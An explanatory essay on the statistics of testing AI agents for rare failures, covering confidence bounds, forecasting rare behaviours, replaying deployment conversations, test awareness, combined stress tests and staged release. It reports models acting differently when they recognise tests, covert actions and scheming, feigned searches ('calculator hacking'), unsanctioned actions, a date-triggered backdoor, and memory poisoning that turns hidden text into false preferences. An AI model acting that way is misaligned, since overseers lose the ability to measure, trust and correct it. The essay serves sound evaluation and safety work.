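### No failures in n runs

Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

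(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A single failure in those 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%. At 1,000 runs a day, a 1% failure rate means 10 failures a day on average. To support the first section's claim that the agent overpays without approval in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

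Repeating the same claims helps less than testing the same number of different ones. If the shop tests 30 claims ten times each, and the agent nearly always treats the same claim the same way, the trial gives little more information than running each claim once, for which the bound is about 10%. The bound also applies only to the mix of claims in the trial.

Small trials can miss failures that are fairly common. In an August 2026 trial by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI system took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 4.5% to 14%. At a rate of 8%, a trial of ten runs would have a 43% chance of showing no unsanctioned actions.

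### Thirty clean days

A test of an agent that runs continuously also has to cover enough time. If the hazard rate is a constant λ per day, the probability that an agent runs for 30 days without failing is e^(−30λ). The probability that ten agents all do so is e^(−300λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 0.01. Ten 30-day runs without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the hazard rate is at most about 1% per day. Under the same assumption, 300 one-day runs without a failure give the same bound, but they don't test agents that have accumulated more than a day's notes.

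If the hazard can change over time, the ten runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the total chance of failure within the first 30 days is at most 26%. They give no information about day 31. For each assumption about the hazard, the table gives the highest chance of failure by day 60 that is consistent with ten clean 30-day runs, at the same confidence level.

| How the hazard changes | Failure by day 60 |
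|---|---|
| Constant | 45% |
| Grows in proportion to time | 70% |
| Grows with the square of time | 91% |

A rising hazard is plausible for an agent that learns from its own records, like Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which became unsafe only at round 60.

Engineers shorten long tests by increasing the stress. A manufacturer might run a component at a high temperature and use a known relationship between heat and wear to estimate how long it would last at normal temperature. The shop could similarly give its agent 30,000 claims in two days, or start it with a month's worth of notes.

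An accelerated test assumes that the agent fails the same way it would at normal speed, and that the tester knows how to convert the failure rate in the test into the normal one. Suppose a failure requires two hostile notes in the same file. A test with ten times the usual number of hostile notes has about 100 times as many pairs, so dividing the measured failure rate by ten would overstate the normal risk about tenfold.

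Some failures also depend on events that happen over time, such as an approval expiring, customers sharing a trick online, or the shop replacing the model. Shen proposes testing for these directly by ageing an agent's records, interrupting its work and changing its model between sessions. The tester would then measure, for example, how many of the agent's current beliefs are out of date, whether it can identify which actions it has completed, and whether it detects that a goal has expired.

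Reynolds makes a similar case for retesting abilities after a delay. His profile stability index correlates a system's scores on ten abilities before a disturbance with its scores afterward. The index would detect a change in the system's relative strengths, but if every score fell by half, the correlation would still be perfect. A test of the refund agent therefore also needs an absolute limit on failures.

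### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific output, they can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, even if the output never occurs in the test.

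Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, its logarithm approximately follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test, and the others continue the pattern by multiplying −ln Q by 0.75 at each step.

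| Queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

None of the 1,000 test queries is likely to cause a failure on a single attempt. But among 100,000 queries, the shop should expect at least one that causes a failure about once in 160 attempts.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make or use each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models.

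The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries rather than only the most dangerous ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

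If a forecast of one failure in 10,000 claims is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the shop could see one failure a day or one every hundred days. The forecast is still more useful than a trial of 1,000 claims with no failures, which can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, but they didn't test this. An adaptive attacker looks for the most dangerous queries instead of drawing them at random, so the number of attempts no longer determines the risk in the same way. The largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas a popular model can receive billions a day.

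*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an extreme example of a change in conditions: a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary test queries would not reveal this. Hilton therefore thinks methods that examine a model's internal workings are more promising, but his team's experiments used transformers with only one to four layers.

Another recent method, described in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blends the tested model with another one and extrapolates from the blends to estimate how often the tested model shows rare harmful behaviours. The paper reports that this took a thirtieth of the usual number of runs for Qwen 3 4B. The estimate could be misleading if the two models fail in different ways, for example if one tends to insult people by calling them "numbskull" and the other "buffoon".

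### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make a test before deployment resemble actual use by starting from old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off conversations with a previous model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

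When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the live system. The researchers estimate that without those differences, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

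An agent is harder to replay because its tools act on the outside world. Replaying last month's refunds with live tools, for example, would pay them again. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and another model tried to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

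The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how an agent changes over a month of its own decisions. It is also still limited by sample size. Williams and colleagues point out that a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

The rates can also change after release even if the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those periods.

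### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. Suppose it breaks the refund policy in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and breaks the policy in only 1% of those. The shop would measure a failure rate of 2.8%. More runs would make this figure more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

Models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than their predecessors. These scores depend partly on the choice of real conversations.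 In one experiment, which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings.

Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Much of this difference seemed to come from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Replaying real claims would therefore make the shop's test harder to recognise.

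A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to an alignment test in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Written reasoning can understate awareness because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Some safety improvements are hard to interpret because models can recognise tests. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But according to the summary of Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming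 Training* (2025), the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates these results. The training may have made the models more honest in general, or part of the improvement may occur only when they suspect a test.

The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between settings, and another that found voiced awareness had little effect. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being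 tested so often.

Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that thinks its payments are simulated may take risks it would avoid with real money.

### A combined stress test

Even a realistic test can miss failures that occur only under two stresses at once. To find these, the shop could test every combination of attack, recursion depth and duration. Recursion depth is the number of times the agent summarizes information before using it.

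| Stress | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Ordinary customers | One customer in 50 is an adaptive attacker |
| Recursion depth | Agent reads the original records | Agent reads a summary it has rewritten ten times |
| Duration | One day | Thirty days |

Three stresses at two levels each give eight combinations, or cells. The shop would run all eight with each architecture it wanted to compare, keeping the base model the same. For example, one design might store free-form notes, while another might give every note a source and an expiry date. If the shop changed the model as well, it couldn't tell which change had made the difference.

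The system around a model can matter a great deal. In the competition run by Jain and colleagues, defences built on the same model performed very differently. The teams' attack programs, which also used that model, differed almost as much, with success rates spanning 23.3 percentage points.

The shop should decide before the test what counts as instability. It could count a run as failed the first time the agent pays the wrong person or amount, rejects a valid claim, or follows a customer's instruction that conflicts with policy. Staff should also change the policy near the end of each run and count the run as failed if the agent doesn't apply the change. Recording when each failure happens would show whether the hazard is rising.

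Suppose the shop wants to tell a design that fails in 5% of runs from one that fails in 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs per cell for each design is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

Testing eight cells takes about 3,450 runs per design, or 6,900 for two designs. If the shop compares the designs separately in all eight cells, it has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 700 runs per cell.

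The long runs account for most of the operating time. Four cells with 430 runs of 30 days each add up to about 52,000 days of operation per design, so the shop would almost certainly have to accelerate these runs. It could also start with 108 runs per cell, which gives 432 runs at each level of each stress, enough to detect an average effect of the same size. It could then concentrate on the cells that look worst.

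### Interactions that separate tests miss

The table shows invented failure rates for one design under two of the stresses.

| | One day | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive attackers | 5% | 13% |

If the attack and the duration caused failures independently, the combined rate would be about 8%. The other five percentage points come from an interaction between the two, which testing each stress separately would not reveal. Detecting an interaction of this size with the same 80% power takes about 715 runs in each of the four combinations, more than the simple comparison between designs requires.

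Memory poisoning is a likely source of such interactions. In the version that Jiang and colleagues tested, an attacker hides text in routine material such as emails, and the agent stores that text as a user's preference. When the agent later receives a harmful request that it would normally refuse, it retrieves the false preference and treats it as a reason to comply. A test would miss this if it ended before the harmful request or had no attacker, however long it ran.

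Recursion depth can interact with both attack and deployment length. A customer might falsely tell the refund agent that the shop waives receipts for regular buyers. At first, the agent's notes attribute this to the customer. After several rewrites, the summary might read "receipts waived for regular buyers", and weeks later the agent could apply it to everyone. This failure requires an attacker, repeated summaries and enough time for another claim that the false rule covers.

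Existing benchmarks cover parts of this design. Jiang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks over multiple turns and, in some cases, with memory. Jain and colleagues varied the number of attempts and whether the defender remembered earlier ones, but their main comparison used simulated text tasks without working tools. In their goal-drift experiments, Arike and colleagues combined pressure with different lengths of time spent on another goal. None of these studies varied attack, recursion depth and duration in combination while comparing system architectures built on the same model.

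### Releasing in stages

A staged release continues the test with real customers while limiting the harm from each failure. The shop might move to the next stage only if staff find no failures in the current one.

| Stage | Claims per day | Days | Bound after a clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every decision | 30 | 10 | 1% |
| Staff check every decision the next day | 300 | 10 | 0.1% |
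| Full use, with every decision checked | 1,000 | 30 | 0.01% |

If the true failure rate is 1%, the first stage has a 95% chance of revealing it, and staff can stop the wrong payments before they go out. An immediate full release would produce about ten failures a day.

The bounds depend on what share of failures the checks catch. If staff or monitoring software notice only half of all failures, a stage with no detected failures gives a bound twice as high as it would if they noticed every one. The shop can estimate the detection rate by planting known errors among the agent's decisions.

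Monitoring can also warn developers before a failure occurs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries to see how close the model is to failing. Williams and colleagues apply the same graders before and after release, so developers can check their forecasts and correct the test.

Limiting the first stage of deployment let OpenAI pause access to its long-running model when internal use revealed problems that its tests had missed.

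Staging is less effective against an attacker who waits for the full release, when there is more to steal. It can't make an irreversible failure acceptable, so the shop would still need hard limits on what the agent can do at every stage. It also won't reveal a problem that takes six months to develop if each stage lasts only a few weeks. To get some warning, the shop could keep a few closely monitored agents several months ahead of the others in accumulated notes and decisions, and pause the rest if one of these older agents starts to fail.
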